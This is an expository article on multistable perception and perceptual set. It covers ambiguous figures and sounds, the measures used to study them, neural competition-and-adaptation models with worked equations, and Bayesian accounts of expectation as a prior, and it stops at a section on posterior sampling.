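# Perceptual set and ambiguous figures and sounds: how far expectation selects what is perceived

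## Ambiguous figures, ambiguous sounds and the idea of a perceptual set

In multistable perception, an observer perceives an unchanging stimulus, such as a line drawing or a repeating sound, in several mutually exclusive ways, usually alternating between them. When there are only two ways, it is usually called bistable perception. The percept is what the observer perceives at a given moment, and a reversal is a change of percept while the stimulus stays the same. Psychologists have long used such stimuli to study how far people perceive what they expect to. Perceptual set is a readiness to perceive one thing rather than another, whether it comes from instruction, context or experience.

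### The Necker cube and other standard figures

The best-known example comes from crystallography. In 1832 Louis Albert Necker described a "sudden and involuntary change" in engraved drawings of crystals in *Observations on some remarkable optical phænomena seen in Switzerland*, a letter to the physicist David Brewster. His figure was a rhomboid, a slanted box with opposite corners marked A and X. The drawing was meant to show A nearest to the viewer, but on repeated looking X sometimes came forward and A went back, and the whole solid seemed to tilt the other way. Later writers replaced the rhomboid with a cube, now called the Necker cube.

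The cube consists of two overlapping squares of the same size, the second shifted up and to the right of the first by about half a side, with straight lines joining their matching corners. Every line is solid, including those that a real box would hide. The drawing can look like a cube with its lower-left square in front, seen from slightly above, or like a cube with its upper-right square in front, seen from below.

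One drawing fits both cubes because a flat picture leaves out depth. Each corner of a solid has a position (x, y, z), where x runs across, y runs up and z runs away from the viewer. A projection straight onto the page keeps x and y and drops z. Replacing every z with −z makes near corners far and far corners near, but it moves no line on the page, and the new solid is still a cube because the mirror image of a cube is a cube. (The two-squares recipe draws the depth edges on a slant by convention, but the same swap works.) A photograph of a wire cube would normally show which face is farther, because that face would appear smaller, but the Necker drawing lacks this clue.

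The lines fit any set of depths, but most of these would give crooked wire shapes that go unmentioned. The count of two interpretations therefore depends partly on the observer. Observers also have a well-documented bias towards the cube seen from above, as Safavi, Rolland and colleagues (2025) describe in *Perceptual multistability*.

Necker at first thought the change was mental. Then he noticed a particular sensation in his eye whenever the solid flipped, which suggested that the corner he was looking at appeared sharpest and therefore nearest. Necker tested this in three ways. He could bring about either position at will by looking fixedly at corner A or corner X. When he kept his eye steady and slid a convex lens in front of the drawing, so that the image of X took the place of A, the solid flipped at that instant. When he hid one of the two corners by looking through a pinhole in a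 card, the visible corner always looked nearest and the flipping stopped. Later experiments showed that gaze is not the whole explanation, but Necker's trials raised a difficulty for any study of expectation, because anything that changes where people look may also change what they see.

Another standard figure, the duck-rabbit, is a drawing of a head with two long projections that can be seen as the bill of a duck facing one way or the ears of a rabbit facing the other. In the vase-faces figure, associated with the psychologist Edgar Rubin, observers see either a white vase or two black profiles with a gap between them. A third drawing can be seen as a young woman or an old one. The rotating dot sphere is shown on a screen, where dots drift left and right as if painted on a transparent turning ball. Because nothing marks which dots are in front, the ball can seem to turn either way. In binocular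 rivalry, each eye receives a different image, such as a house and a face, and the observer mostly sees one and then the other instead of a blend.

*The Aesthetic Appreciation of Multi-Stable Images* distinguishes ambiguity of depth (the Necker cube), of object (the duck-rabbit), and of figure and ground (the vase). Observers have more control over reversals that change a picture's meaning than over those that only rearrange its depth, according to *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* (Scocchia, Valsecchi and Triesch, 2014). Binocular rivalry differs even more from these figures, because the two eyes receive conflicting pictures rather than one picture with two readings, and patches of both pictures can appear side by side. A result from one of these stimuli is therefore a reason to test for it in another, but it may not hold there.

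Sounds can be ambiguous too. Listeners may hear a sequence of alternating high and low tones as one galloping melody or as two separate streams, and a word repeated without pause can start to sound like other words. Huguet and Rinzel's *Multistability in Perception Dynamics* (2015) also lists cases in smell and touch.

### Three marks and three measures

*Multistable phenomena* (Leopold and Logothetis, 1999) names three properties of the way percepts alternate in all these cases: exclusivity, inevitability and randomness.

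Exclusivity means that an observer does not perceive the same thing in two conflicting ways at once. The cube, for example, appears to face one way or the other. The patchwork that sometimes appears in rivalry strains this rule, but the rule still roughly holds within each patch.

Inevitability means that a reversal will come, given enough time. Huguet and Rinzel say that effort or a strong bias can delay it but not abolish it. This property separates multistable figures from illusions that merely mislead. A hollow mask of a face, for example, is geometrically ambiguous but not multistable, because under suitable lighting it keeps looking convex. Inevitability has exceptions. In *Learning What to See in a Changing World*, Schmack, Weilnhammer and colleagues (2016) had to exclude three volunteers who saw an ambiguous dot sphere turn the same way on every trial, although they saw it in separate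 trials with unambiguous spheres in between, rather than staring at one sphere for minutes. Whether the rule holds for people who do not know that a figure is ambiguous is also disputed.

The timing of the switches between percepts is random. A single percept of the Necker cube typically lasts a few seconds, and the length of one phase predicts the length of the next at most slightly. Most phases are fairly short and a few are very long, so the distribution of lengths rises steeply to a peak and then falls slowly. Researchers usually fit it with a gamma or log-normal curve.

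An experimenter can measure the first percept, which is what the observer perceives when the stimulus appears; dominance duration, which is how long one percept lasts before a reversal; and reversal rate, which is the number of reversals in a given time. Reversal rate depends on the dominance durations, but it can change while each percept keeps the same share of the time. If percept A lasts T_A seconds on average and percept B lasts T_B, the reversal rate is 2/(T_A + T_B) per second and A's share of the time is T_A/(T_A + T_B). With averages of 6 and 4 seconds, an observer has 12 reversals a minute and sees A for 60% of the time. Halving both averages doubles the rate to 24 a minute but leaves A's share at 60%. Perceptual set concerns which percept people favour, and an instruction can make them reverse faster without changing that. Scocchia and colleagues cite such a case, in which observers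 could speed up or slow down binocular rivalry at will but had very little power to keep a chosen image in view.

The first percept should be considered separately, because biases can be much larger at the start than later on. *Rivalry Onset in and around the Fovea* compared one-second glimpses with a full minute of binocular rivalry in nine observers. In the glimpses, the proportions of dominance for the two eyes differed by 0.489 on average, or roughly 74 to 26. Over the full minute, the difference was 0.106, or about 55 to 45. *Onset Rivalry* argues that the opening moment is a distinct form of competition between percepts, though it leaves the mechanism open. If that is right, a hint could determine what people see first without affecting what they see ten seconds later.

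Reversal rates also vary by up to tenfold among normal individuals, according to Leopold and Logothetis. Differences that large can easily hide the effect of an expectation in a comparison between a group that has it and a group that doesn't, so it helps to compare the same people with and without the expectation.

### Perceptual set and mental set

The usual definitions of perceptual set are broad. In 1955 the psychologist Allport described it as a "readiness to perceive particular features of a stimulus", as quoted in Simply Psychology's *Perceptual Set In Psychology*. A Macmillan textbook illustrates the idea with an ambiguous drawing that can be seen as a young or an old woman. What people see in it can depend on which of two unambiguous versions they looked at first. Neither definition includes a mechanism. The readiness could lie in how the brain processes the image, where the person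 looks, or which answer the person has ready, and much of the research on ambiguous figures is an attempt to distinguish these possibilities.

Mental set is a problem-solving effect, distinct from perceptual set, in which a familiar method comes to mind and keeps out a simpler one. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* traces the classic demonstration to Luchins's experiments with water jars, and *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness training, used a version of the same task. In one problem, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the goal is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill B, then take away A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 6 = 100). After ten problems that can be solved this way, the solver gets jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The same method still works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but a solver fixed on it misses the simpler 23 − 3.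 Luchins described this as "the habit masters the individual", a phrase quoted in *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*.

Mental set and perceptual set both depend on past experience, but they need not share much else. The jar problem has a better answer that a solver can reason towards step by step, whereas neither view of the Necker cube is better and the reversals happen without any reasoning. The paper that quotes Luchins explains mental set on its own task by people's understanding of the problem and their willingness to explore, not by an inability to detect the alternative. Those factors would be an unlikely explanation for why someone sees the cube facing left.

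### Four things called expectation

"Expectation" covers at least four influences on perception, and an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others. Seriès and Seitz (2013), in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, broadly distinguish contextual expectations, which apply in a particular situation and can change quickly, from structural expectations, which people bring to nearly everything they see. The contextual group needs to be divided further.

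The plainest case of expectation is when an experimenter tells the observer what is coming, such as that the next picture shows an animal or that the same picture will appear again. Asking the observer to try to see the duck is different because it gives them a goal as well as a belief.

Recent experience can influence what people see without their being told what to expect. Someone who has just looked at a flock of ducks is more likely to see the duck in the duck-rabbit. Psychologists call such a bias towards a recent percept priming. Exposure can also make the same percept less likely, because neural responses weaken with continued activity, a process called adaptation. One experiment that Scocchia and colleagues review found biases in both directions. What people saw in binocular rivalry tended to differ from what they had been shown shortly before, but to agree with what they had been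 shown over a longer period.

A learned association links a percept to another event, such as a sound that has usually come before it, and is easily confused with the effect of recent experience. Seriès and Seitz mention that people see the rabbit in the duck-rabbit figure more often at Easter than in October. This could be because people associate rabbits with Easter, because they have spent the week looking at pictures of rabbits, or both.

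Schmack and colleagues designed a task to separate the effect of a learned cue from the effect of what the participant had just seen. A high or low tone came before each dot sphere. On most trials, small differences between the images in the two eyes made the direction of rotation unambiguous. One tone usually came before leftward rotation and the other before rightward, and this pairing switched every 16 to 32 trials. One trial in eight used an ambiguous sphere that looked almost identical to the rest. Because the high and low tones were mixed together, a tone could predict leftward rotation when the participant had just seen a sphere turn right, which allowed the experimenters to measure each effect separately.

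Structural expectations reflect lifelong regularities. For example, light usually comes from above, so people see a shaded disc as a bump if it is bright at the top and as a dimple if it is bright at the bottom. Turning the page upside down reverses the effect. Such expectations can persist even when they contradict explicit knowledge, as when people who know that a mask is hollow still see a convex face. If expectation shapes perception, it is fair to ask which expectation does so, since here the expectation that faces are convex overrides the one based on knowing that the mask is hollow.

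### Why the stimulus must stay the same, and why a report is not enough

In everyday life, expectations and stimuli change together. People expect ducks at ponds, which is also where ducks are found. With an ambiguous figure, experimenters can change the expectation while keeping the drawing the same. If people see a duck more often after one instruction than after another, the drawing cannot explain the difference. Because reversals also happen without any change in expectation, experimenters have to compare how often or how long each interpretation is seen under different expectations. Seriès and Seitz observe that expectations alter appearance most when the input is ambiguous or has competing interpretations, so the size of an effect on a Necker cube is a poor guide to the effect on a coffee cup in good light. Also, even when the drawing is constant, its image on the eye can change. As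 Necker found with the lens, a shift in what falls on the centre of the eye may be enough to reverse the solid.

A harder problem is that the experimenter usually learns about the percept from the observer's answer. In a common classroom demonstration, people glimpse the non-word "sael". Those who expect animals report "seal" and those who expect boats report "sail". They may have seen different words, or they may all have seen the same blur of letters and guessed differently. With a clear stimulus, errors would help to reveal guessing, but an ambiguous figure has no wrong answer, so Schmack and colleagues had no errors to count on their ambiguous trials. Theories differ on whether expectation influences competition among sensory neurons, the assumptions from which the brain infers what is out there, or only how people look and answer. An observer's answer of "duck" is, by itself, compatible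 with all of these theories.

Experimenters can remove part of the problem by changing how participants respond. In Schmack and colleagues' first experiment, participants pressed the left arrow for leftward rotation and the right arrow for rightward, so a tone might have prepared a finger movement without changing what they saw. In the second, participants pressed the space bar once they had decided. Two symbols appeared only after that press, in an unpredictable order, so participants could not prepare in advance the key press for either direction. They then chose the symbol that matched. An unsure participant could still pick the direction the tone had suggested, so the change removes a bias in pressing keys but not a bias in judgement.

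A subtler method is to ask about something that depends on the percept rather than the percept itself. When a wire cube rotates, its apparent direction of rotation depends on which face seems to be in front. Hochberg and Peterson, in work that Scocchia and colleagues describe, asked observers to keep seeing one face in front and then report the direction of rotation. Someone who only wanted to please the experimenters would have to work out the matching answer, which is possible but takes some effort.

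Involuntary eye movements can show what observers perceive without requiring them to report it. When people watch something drift, their eyes repeatedly follow it slowly and then jump back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. Zhang, Marshev and Brascamp (2025), in *The pupil response to perceptual switches*, used it to detect reversals of a rotating sphere while observers reported something else, the orientation of the small triangles that made up the sphere. This also avoids two problems raised in *Perceptual Rivalry*, that button presses can miss very brief percepts and that reporting may itself affect perception. The same paper found that the reflex and the buttons largely agreed on how long percepts lasted, so ordinary reports are still informative. *Novel method to measure temporal windows based on eye movements* points out that earlier eye-movement studies relied on moving patterns.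 Because nystagmus requires motion, it can't be used to detect reversals of a Necker cube on paper.

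## The view that reversals come from competition and adaptation in the senses

The simplest explanation of reversals does not involve expectation. Groups of neurons that signal different percepts compete, and the dominant group responds less the longer it stays active, until another group takes over. On this view, the Necker cube would keep reversing for an observer who expected nothing, and expectation could at most bias a competition already under way.

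### Köhler's satiation theory

In 1940 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed that neural fatigue, or satiation, builds up while someone sees a figure one way, until the other percept replaces it. Some fatigue accumulates for both percepts as viewing continues, so reversals should become more frequent.

Experimenters tested this by trying to tire one percept in advance, having participants stare at an unambiguous version of a figure before they saw the ambiguous one. *Satiation or availability* (Horlitz and O'Leary, 1993) lists the results that researchers took as support. Compared with controls, participants were more likely to see the other version first, saw it for longer in total, and reported more reversals. These results seem to be good evidence for fatigue, since a simple expectation would favour the version just seen. But the participants knew that the figures reversed, had practised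 reversing them, and could probably guess that the experimenters were interested in reversals.

Horlitz and O'Leary suspected that a minute of staring gave people time to think of the other version. They tested 44 students on patterns in which a central contour could belong to a shape on the left or on the right. One group knew the patterns and attended to the unambiguous version for 60 seconds. A second group also knew the patterns but spent that time counting how often two superimposed lights flashed together. A third group attended to the unambiguous version but had not seen the patterns before. Satiation-like results appeared only when people both knew the patterns and attended to the unambiguous version. In another experiment, participants who only imagined the other version during the 60 seconds had results similar to those of participants who saw both versions.

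Attention might strengthen the neural response to a pattern and so increase fatigue, in which case part of Köhler's theory could still hold. It is harder to see why fatigue should depend on having seen the pattern before. The rise in reversal rate is also weak evidence for adaptation, and the case for adaptation now rests mostly on other evidence. Scocchia and colleagues report that the reversal rate for the Necker cube rises over a session even with breaks between blocks, which should have let fatigued neurons recover. They class the rise as learning.

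### Two populations that inhibit each other

Later models keep Köhler's fatigue and add inhibition and noise. Pastukhov, García-Rodríguez and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-stable perception balances stability and sensitivity*, used a simplified version of a model by Laing and Chow. Each percept has its own population of neurons, with one equation for the population's activity and one for its adaptation. For percept A they are:

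τ_r · dr_A/dt = −r_A + F(I_A − β·r_B − φ·a_A + n_A)

τ_a · da_A/dt = −a_A + r_A

Population B has the same equations with A and B exchanged. The symbols have these meanings:

- r_A and r_B are the activities of the two populations, from 0 (silent) to 1 (fully active), and dr_A/dt is the rate at which A's activity changes.
- I_A is the input that A receives from the stimulus. For a balanced figure, I_A and I_B are equal.
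- β is the strength of the inhibition that each population exerts on the other.
- a_A is A's level of adaptation, da_A/dt is its rate of change, and φ sets how strongly adaptation counts against A.
- n_A is noise, a random disturbance that drifts up and down over about a tenth of a second.
- τ_r and τ_a are time constants. Activity settles within about 10 milliseconds (τ_r), whereas adaptation takes seconds to build up or fade (τ_a, between 1 and 8 seconds).
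- F is an S-shaped curve, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/k)) with k = 0.1, which turns the net input in the brackets into activity. A net input of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, +0.3 gives about 0.95 and −0.3 about 0.05.

Each population's activity moves quickly towards the level that its net input supports, and its adaptation slowly follows that activity. Without adaptation or noise, reversals would not occur, because whichever population became more active would inhibit the other indefinitely.

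One cycle is easier to follow if we leave out the noise and treat F as a switch, so that a population is fully active when its net input is above zero and silent otherwise. For convenience, rather than from measurements, we set both inputs to 0.7, β to 1.75, φ to 1 and τ_a to 4 seconds.

| Moment | Adaptation of A | Adaptation of B | Net input to A | Net input to B | Percept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
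| A has just taken over | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 | −1.75 | A |
| 3.4 seconds later | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | −1.35 | A, about to end |
| Just after the reversal | 0.7 | 0.3 | −1.75 | +0.4 | B |

At the start, B has only just stopped being active, so it is more adapted than A. A's net input is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which keeps it on. B's is 0.7 − 1.75 − 0.7 = −1.75, mostly because A is inhibiting it. While A stays active, its adaptation climbs towards 1 as 1 − 0.7e^(−t/4), and B's fades towards 0 as 0.7e^(−t/4), where t is the time in seconds. After 3.4 seconds, A's adaptation reaches 0.7 and cancels its input. A switches off and stops inhibiting B, so B switches on and inhibits A. The observer sees the cube flip, and the process repeats with the roles exchanged.

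*Short term synaptic depression improves information transfer in perceptual multistability* (Kilpatrick, 2012) analyses a model in which the connections between neurons weaken, rather than the neurons themselves, so the dominant population gradually suppresses the other less. Modellers have also applied this kind of competition to sequences of tones.

Chemical evidence supports a role for inhibition. Van Loon and colleagues, whose work Scocchia and colleagues review, found in simulations that stronger inhibition should slow reversals. They then estimated levels of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, in people's visual cortex. People with more GABA had slower reversals, and lorazepam, a drug that stimulates GABA receptors, slowed them further. Lorazepam acts on the whole brain, so its effect is little evidence of where the competition takes place, but the GABA measurements were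 specific to visual cortex.

### Reversals driven by adaptation and reversals driven by noise

If φ drops from 1 to 0.5 and everything else stays the same, A's net input never falls below 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, however long A stays active, so only noise can end its dominance. A chance dip of more than 0.2 silences A briefly, during which B can become active and take over.

Reversals driven by adaptation and reversals driven by noise should produce different distributions of dominance durations. With strong adaptation and little noise, reversals come at nearly regular intervals, and the durations form a bell curve around their average. With noise and no adaptation (φ = 0), the dip needed to cause a reversal stays the same size throughout the phase, so the chance of a reversal in the next second is the same whether A has lasted one second or twenty. The durations then follow an exponential distribution,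 in which the shortest phases are the most common.

Human durations fall in between. Researchers fit them with a gamma curve proportional to t^(α−1)·e^(−λt), where t is the duration, λ sets the time scale and α sets the shape. With α = 1 the curve is exponential, and as α grows it approaches a bell shape. The standard deviation is the mean divided by √α. Pastukhov and colleagues collected 24 data sets from 15 observers, who watched a Necker cube, a rotating dot sphere or binocular rivalry in five-minute blocks. The average α was about 3.7, which makes the standard deviation roughly half the mean. A mixture of adaptation and noise would produce such a curve. A neural population that has just become dominant has adapted little, so only a large dip in its activity can end its dominance, and very short phases are rare. As it adapts, smaller dips are enough.

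The gamma shape of the curve rules out pure noise and clockwork adaptation but little else, so it is weak evidence for the proportions of the mixture, though some researchers have inferred them from it. Pastukhov and colleagues varied the strengths of input, inhibition, adaptation and noise over wide ranges. They found that about 57% of the possible combinations of input, inhibition and adaptation gave human-like curves for some setting of the noise and the speed of adaptation.

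Pastukhov and colleagues computed a running average of how long and how recently each percept had dominated, using the adaptation equation with the observer's reports in place of neural activity. The value at each reversal correlated with the length of the phase that followed, with a mean correlation of about 0.25. The correlation vanished when the researchers shuffled the order of the phases. It accounts for only about 6% of the variation in phase length, which helps to explain why earlier researchers missed it.

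Only about 3% of the model's possible settings reproduced both how long an observer's percepts lasted and the effect of earlier percepts. For 21 of the 24 data sets, adaptation alone could not cause a reversal at these settings, though they were close to the point where it could. In this model, noise usually ends a percept, and adaptation determines how much noise is needed.

Two further experiments each isolate one of these factors. Kang and Blake, in work that Scocchia and colleagues describe, briefly removed the suppressed image during binocular rivalry. When it returned, it dominated for longer, as expected if rest lets the neurons responding to it recover. Brascamp, van Ee and colleagues (2006), in *The time course of binocular rivalry reveals a fundamental role of noise*, found evidence for noise in incomplete changes of percept. They asked four observers to report rivalry at 16 combinations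 of contrast in the two eyes. Between clear percepts the observers often saw a mixture for a second or more, and in some conditions about half of these mixtures ended with a return to the image they had just lost. If adaptation alone drove the change, the adapted side should have kept losing. Three existing models based on inhibition and adaptation did not reproduce these results at their original settings.

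The noise term n_A may not represent real randomness, however. The networks in *Dynamical modeling of multi-scale variability in neuronal competition* had a constant input and no random term, yet they matched the usual findings on rivalry, including its irregular timing. The term may instead stand for complicated activity inside the network that the two-population model leaves out.

### Levelt's propositions

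Models of this kind also have to account for what happens when the stimulus itself becomes stronger. In a 1965 monograph on binocular rivalry, Willem Levelt set out four propositions about stimulus strength, by which he meant the contrast of an image's contours and how densely they fill it. Brascamp, Klink and Levelt (2015), in *The ‘laws’ of binocular rivalry*, paraphrase them roughly as follows:

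1. Strengthening one eye's image increases the share of time for which the observer sees it.
2. It does this by shortening the phases of the other eye's image, without lengthening its own.
3. It therefore makes reversals more frequent.
4. Strengthening both images equally also makes reversals more frequent.

Levelt derived all four from the single assumption that the average time each image stays in view depends only on the strength of the other image and falls as that strength rises. Surprisingly, this means that strengthening an image makes it return sooner but does not make it stay in view longer.

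That turned out to be true only part of the time. In the 2006 contrast experiment, raising the contrast in one eye mainly shortened the other eye's phases when the other eye's contrast was high. When the other eye's contrast was low, raising the contrast mainly lengthened the phases of the eye that received the increase. In both cases, a change in one eye mostly affects the phase durations of the higher-contrast image. Brascamp and colleagues modified the propositions accordingly and argued that the new versions also apply to many other bistable stimuli.

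### Where an expectation could enter

The equations have no term for expectation, but I_A is an obvious place to include it. If expecting percept A adds a little activity to population A, the effect is the same as a small increase in I_A.

In the noise-free example with φ = 1, each percept lasts 3.4 seconds. If a modest expectation raises A's input from 0.7 to 0.8, A stays on until its adaptation reaches 0.8, and its phases lengthen to 5.0 seconds. B's phases also lengthen, to 3.9 seconds, because B has more time to recover while A is on. A's share of the time rises from 50% to 56%, and reversals continue but happen less often. They would stop only if A's input reached 1, because adaptation cannot rise above that level.

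When noise causes most of the switches, a smaller extra input has the same effect. With φ = 0.5, a tired population A needs a dip of 0.2 to lose dominance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, about the level at which Pastukhov and colleagues typically matched their observers, an extra input of 0.02 makes such a dip noticeably rarer. By a rough estimate, A's phases become a quarter longer and its share again rises to about 56%, with a fifth of the extra input. Kilpatrick shows more generally that, when noise alone causes the switching, dominance times depend exponentially on the strength of the input. If most observers are in this region, it would not be surprising if a weak hint measurably affected how they perceive an ambiguous figure.

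The extra input need not lengthen A's phases. If the inhibition is weak enough, a suppressed population can become dominant as soon as it has recovered, even if its rival has not weakened. Extra input to A then brings A back sooner and shortens B's phases, as in Levelt's original second proposition. An experimenter who looks only for longer duck phases could therefore miss an effect of expectation that shortens the rabbit phases. The share of time spent seeing the duck increases in both cases, so it is the safer measure.

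Expectation could also strengthen signals that are already present. Scocchia and colleagues describe a model by Klink and colleagues in which voluntary control multiplies the signals that pass from a lower stage of processing to a higher one. Multiplication has no effect when there is no signal, so this kind of influence could make someone more likely to see the duck in a duck-rabbit figure but couldn't make them see a duck on a blank page.

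Adaptation works against whatever the observer has just been seeing, so the basic model has trouble explaining what happens when a figure appears briefly, disappears for several seconds and comes back. The population that was just active should be more fatigued, yet observers tend to see the figure the same way again, and reversals can become about a hundred times slower than in continuous viewing. Noest and colleagues accounted for this by adding a slow facilitation that favours the recent percept when the stimulus reappears. Fatigue and inhibition alone are therefore not enough to explain how what someone has just seen affects what they see next.

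The equations also do not specify where any extra input comes from. A hint, a slightly darker line or a shift of gaze could each raise I_A by the same amount.

### Do reversals start outside the senses?

Leopold and Logothetis proposed in 1999 that interpretations do compete in visual areas, but that reversals start elsewhere. They suggested that frontal and parietal areas, which help to plan actions, repeatedly check the current interpretation by forcing the visual system to reorganise its input. In ordinary vision these checks go unnoticed because the same interpretation wins each time. With an ambiguous figure, a different interpretation can win, and the observer sees a reversal. A reversal would then be something like an eye movement, an exploratory act that produces a new percept.

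They called the idea speculative but had several kinds of evidence for it. Successive dominance durations seemed to be independent of each other, whereas under a fatigue model, a percept that has been suppressed for longer should then dominate for longer. The lengths of time the eyes rest on one point before moving are similarly independent and have a similarly skewed distribution. Observers could also influence the rate of reversals. In binocular rivalry, untrained people's rate was nearly three times as high when they tried to alternate quickly as when they tried to alternate slowly, and in one study ten days of practice improved control of the rate three- to eightfold. Eye movements could not explain this control, because it persisted with afterimages, which move with the eye. Reversal rates also varied with mood disorders and personality, which have no obvious connection with visual fatigue.

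The brain evidence was more direct. Ricci and Blundo tested 40 patients with damage on one side of the brain. Patients with frontal damage had great difficulty switching between the views of an ambiguous figure, while those with damage only at the back, where the visual areas are, did as well as controls. Lumer and colleagues compared brain activity during binocular rivalry with activity during a replay in which the images themselves changed at the times the observer had reported reversals. Several frontal and parietal areas were active during rivalry but not during the replay.

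Recordings from monkeys had shown that the activity of some visual neurons follows what the animal perceives rather than the image itself. These neurons were rare in the earliest cortical areas but made up nearly all the responsive cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area. This pattern is consistent with competition within the visual system. But in most of the percept-related cells in other areas, activity changed only briefly around the reversal, which Leopold and Logothetis interpreted as a possible response to a command from outside the visual system.

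Defenders of the sensory view have a good answer to the objection that successive durations seemed independent. Pastukhov and colleagues measured a small effect of perceptual history on durations, and noise explains why it is so small. *An alternating renewal process describes the buildup of perceptual segregation* reports simulations in which successive durations correlate strongly when adaptation drives the switching and only weakly when noise does. A skewed distribution of durations also does little to identify the mechanism, since many settings of the competition model produce one.

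Voluntary control is compatible with both views. If trying harder amplifies the signals for both percepts, reversals should speed up for the same reason they do when both images gain contrast, without any command to reverse. Researchers also disagree about how much control people have. Leopold and Logothetis saw a great deal, while Safavi and colleagues call control over switching limited, although extensive training on a task can bias dominance towards the trained features. The GABA results place at least one source of the differences between people within visual cortex.

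The brain scans show that frontal and parietal areas are active around the time of a reversal, but not that their activity comes first. They might be responding to the change, for example because it is surprising. The replay was meant to control for this, but a real change of image may not be as surprising as a change with no visible cause. The results from patients are harder for this view to explain. Frontal damage may make it difficult to find the second interpretation, or to follow an instruction to switch, while spontaneous reversals continue. But if the whole process took place in the visual areas, we would expect some impairment in the patients whose visual areas were damaged.

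The two positions are closer than they first appear, because the competition model does not specify where its noise comes from. The equations could represent a signal from the frontal cortex as a brief disturbance to n_A or I_A, without changing how inhibition and adaptation work. To tell the two positions apart, researchers would need to know whether frontal and parietal activity changes before activity in the visual cortex does, which Leopold and Logothetis themselves listed as an open question.

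## The view that perception is inference and expectation is a prior

In the nineteenth century the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz suggested that perception involves unconscious inference. The image on the eye fits many arrangements of objects, so the brain has to infer which one is likely from the image and what it already knows of the world. Safavi and colleagues trace the leading computational theories of multistable perception back to this suggestion. In these theories an expectation is a prior, the probability of an interpretation before the current image is taken into account. If perception is inference, the extra input that one percept receives in the competition model reflects how probable that percept is. The competition model alone does not specify why the percept should receive it.

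### Bayes' rule and the effect of ambiguity

Bayes' rule states how a prior should combine with evidence. For two interpretations A and B of the same image, the simplest form uses odds:

P(A | image) / P(B | image) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(image | A) / P(image | B)]

The left side is the posterior odds, which is how much more probable A is than B given the image. P(A) / P(B) is the prior odds. The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of this image if A were there divided by its probability if B were. Odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x/(1 + x).

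A perfect Necker cube has a likelihood ratio of 1, because both possible solid cubes, A and B, would project exactly these lines. The posterior therefore equals the prior, so a prior of 0.5 for cube A gives a posterior of 0.5, and a prior of 0.8 gives 0.8. If shading and perspective make the image 99 times as probable under A as under B, a prior of 0.5 gives posterior odds of 99 to 1, or a probability of 0.99. A prior of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1, gives posterior odds of 4 × 99 = 396 to 1, or a probability of about 0.997.

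| Evidence for A over B | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 | Posterior from a prior of 0.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.073 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.997 | about 0.007 |

This is why expectation should matter most when the stimulus is ambiguous. The prior is just as strong in the bottom row as in the top one, since it multiplies the odds by four in both, but close to certainty there is little room left to move. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

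log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

On this scale the stronger prior adds 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) whatever the picture looks like. So if people combine expectation and evidence by Bayes' rule, the two effects should add together.

A strong enough prior can still outweigh clear evidence. If A has a prior probability of 0.001, evidence favouring it by 99 to 1 raises its probability only to about 0.09. Similarly, a hollow mask may look convex because hollow faces are rare, but Bayes' rule does not explain why that prior should outweigh the observer's knowledge that the mask is hollow.

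### The preference for seeing cubes from above

The view-from-above bias is the best candidate for a lifelong prior on the Necker cube. Most things people look at are below eye level, on the ground or on a table, so people see the tops of boxes more often than the undersides. Dobbins and Grossmann (2010), in *Asymmetries in Perception of 3D Orientation*, measured the bias with wire cubes that rotated on a screen. A cube turning about a roughly vertical axis could look tilted down and turning one way, or tilted up and turning the other. Observers reported only the direction of rotation, and the experimenters used it to work out which tilt each observer had seen.

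In the first experiment, six observers judged cubes in quick succession, either singly or as the highlighted member of a five-by-five array. They saw the cube from above more than 90% of the time in both arrangements. When the cubes turned about a horizontal axis instead, so that the ambiguity was between views from the left and right, the group had no preference. This contrast is good evidence for an explanation based on experience, because the everyday world is asymmetric between up and down but not between left and right. Both authors were among the six observers, which is not ideal, but with the array all six saw the cube from above more than 90% of the time.

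The bias shrank with longer viewing. When six observers watched a single cube for 15 seconds, they saw it from above about 70% of the time on average. Three saw it from above about 85% of the time, while one had no overall bias. Even that observer almost always saw the cube from above first, but lost the preference within two seconds.

A constant prior does not by itself explain this decline, but the competition model explains it fairly easily. When a cube first appears, neither population of neurons has adapted to it, so a small constant advantage can determine which population prevails nearly every time. A few seconds later, the populations differ in how much they have adapted, and the same advantage has less effect. The bias may well come from experience and still act through ordinary competition.

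No one knows whether people could unlearn it. Dobbins and Grossmann suggest testing players of a virtual-reality game set on a space station, where tools come out of the ceiling.

### Why a posterior does not reverse

With a constant image and a constant prior, Bayes' rule gives a constant posterior. An ideal observer of a Necker cube would therefore stay unsure, giving one interpretation a fixed probability of 0.5 or perhaps 0.7, and would never experience a reversal. Leptourgos, Notredame and colleagues (2020) argue in *Circular inference in bistable perception* that a brain that represented its own uncertainty ought to recognise an ambiguous figure as ambiguous, instead of seeing a definite cube. If the observer always saw the most probable interpretation, a posterior of 0.7 for the view from above would mean never seeing the cube from below. Any inference account of reversals has to add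 something to Bayes' rule, and theorists disagree about what.

### Sampling from the posterior

Calculating a full posterior for a real scene would take far too much computation. Statisticians often draw samples from the posterior instead, so that each interpretation comes up about as often as it is probable. If the brain does this, the percept is the current sample. Schrater and Sundareswara (2006), in *Theory and Dynamics of Perceptual Bistability*, proposed that the brain keeps drawing new interpretations and switches when a new one has a higher value than the discounted value of the current one. Because of the discount, an equally good interpretation can eventually replace the current one.

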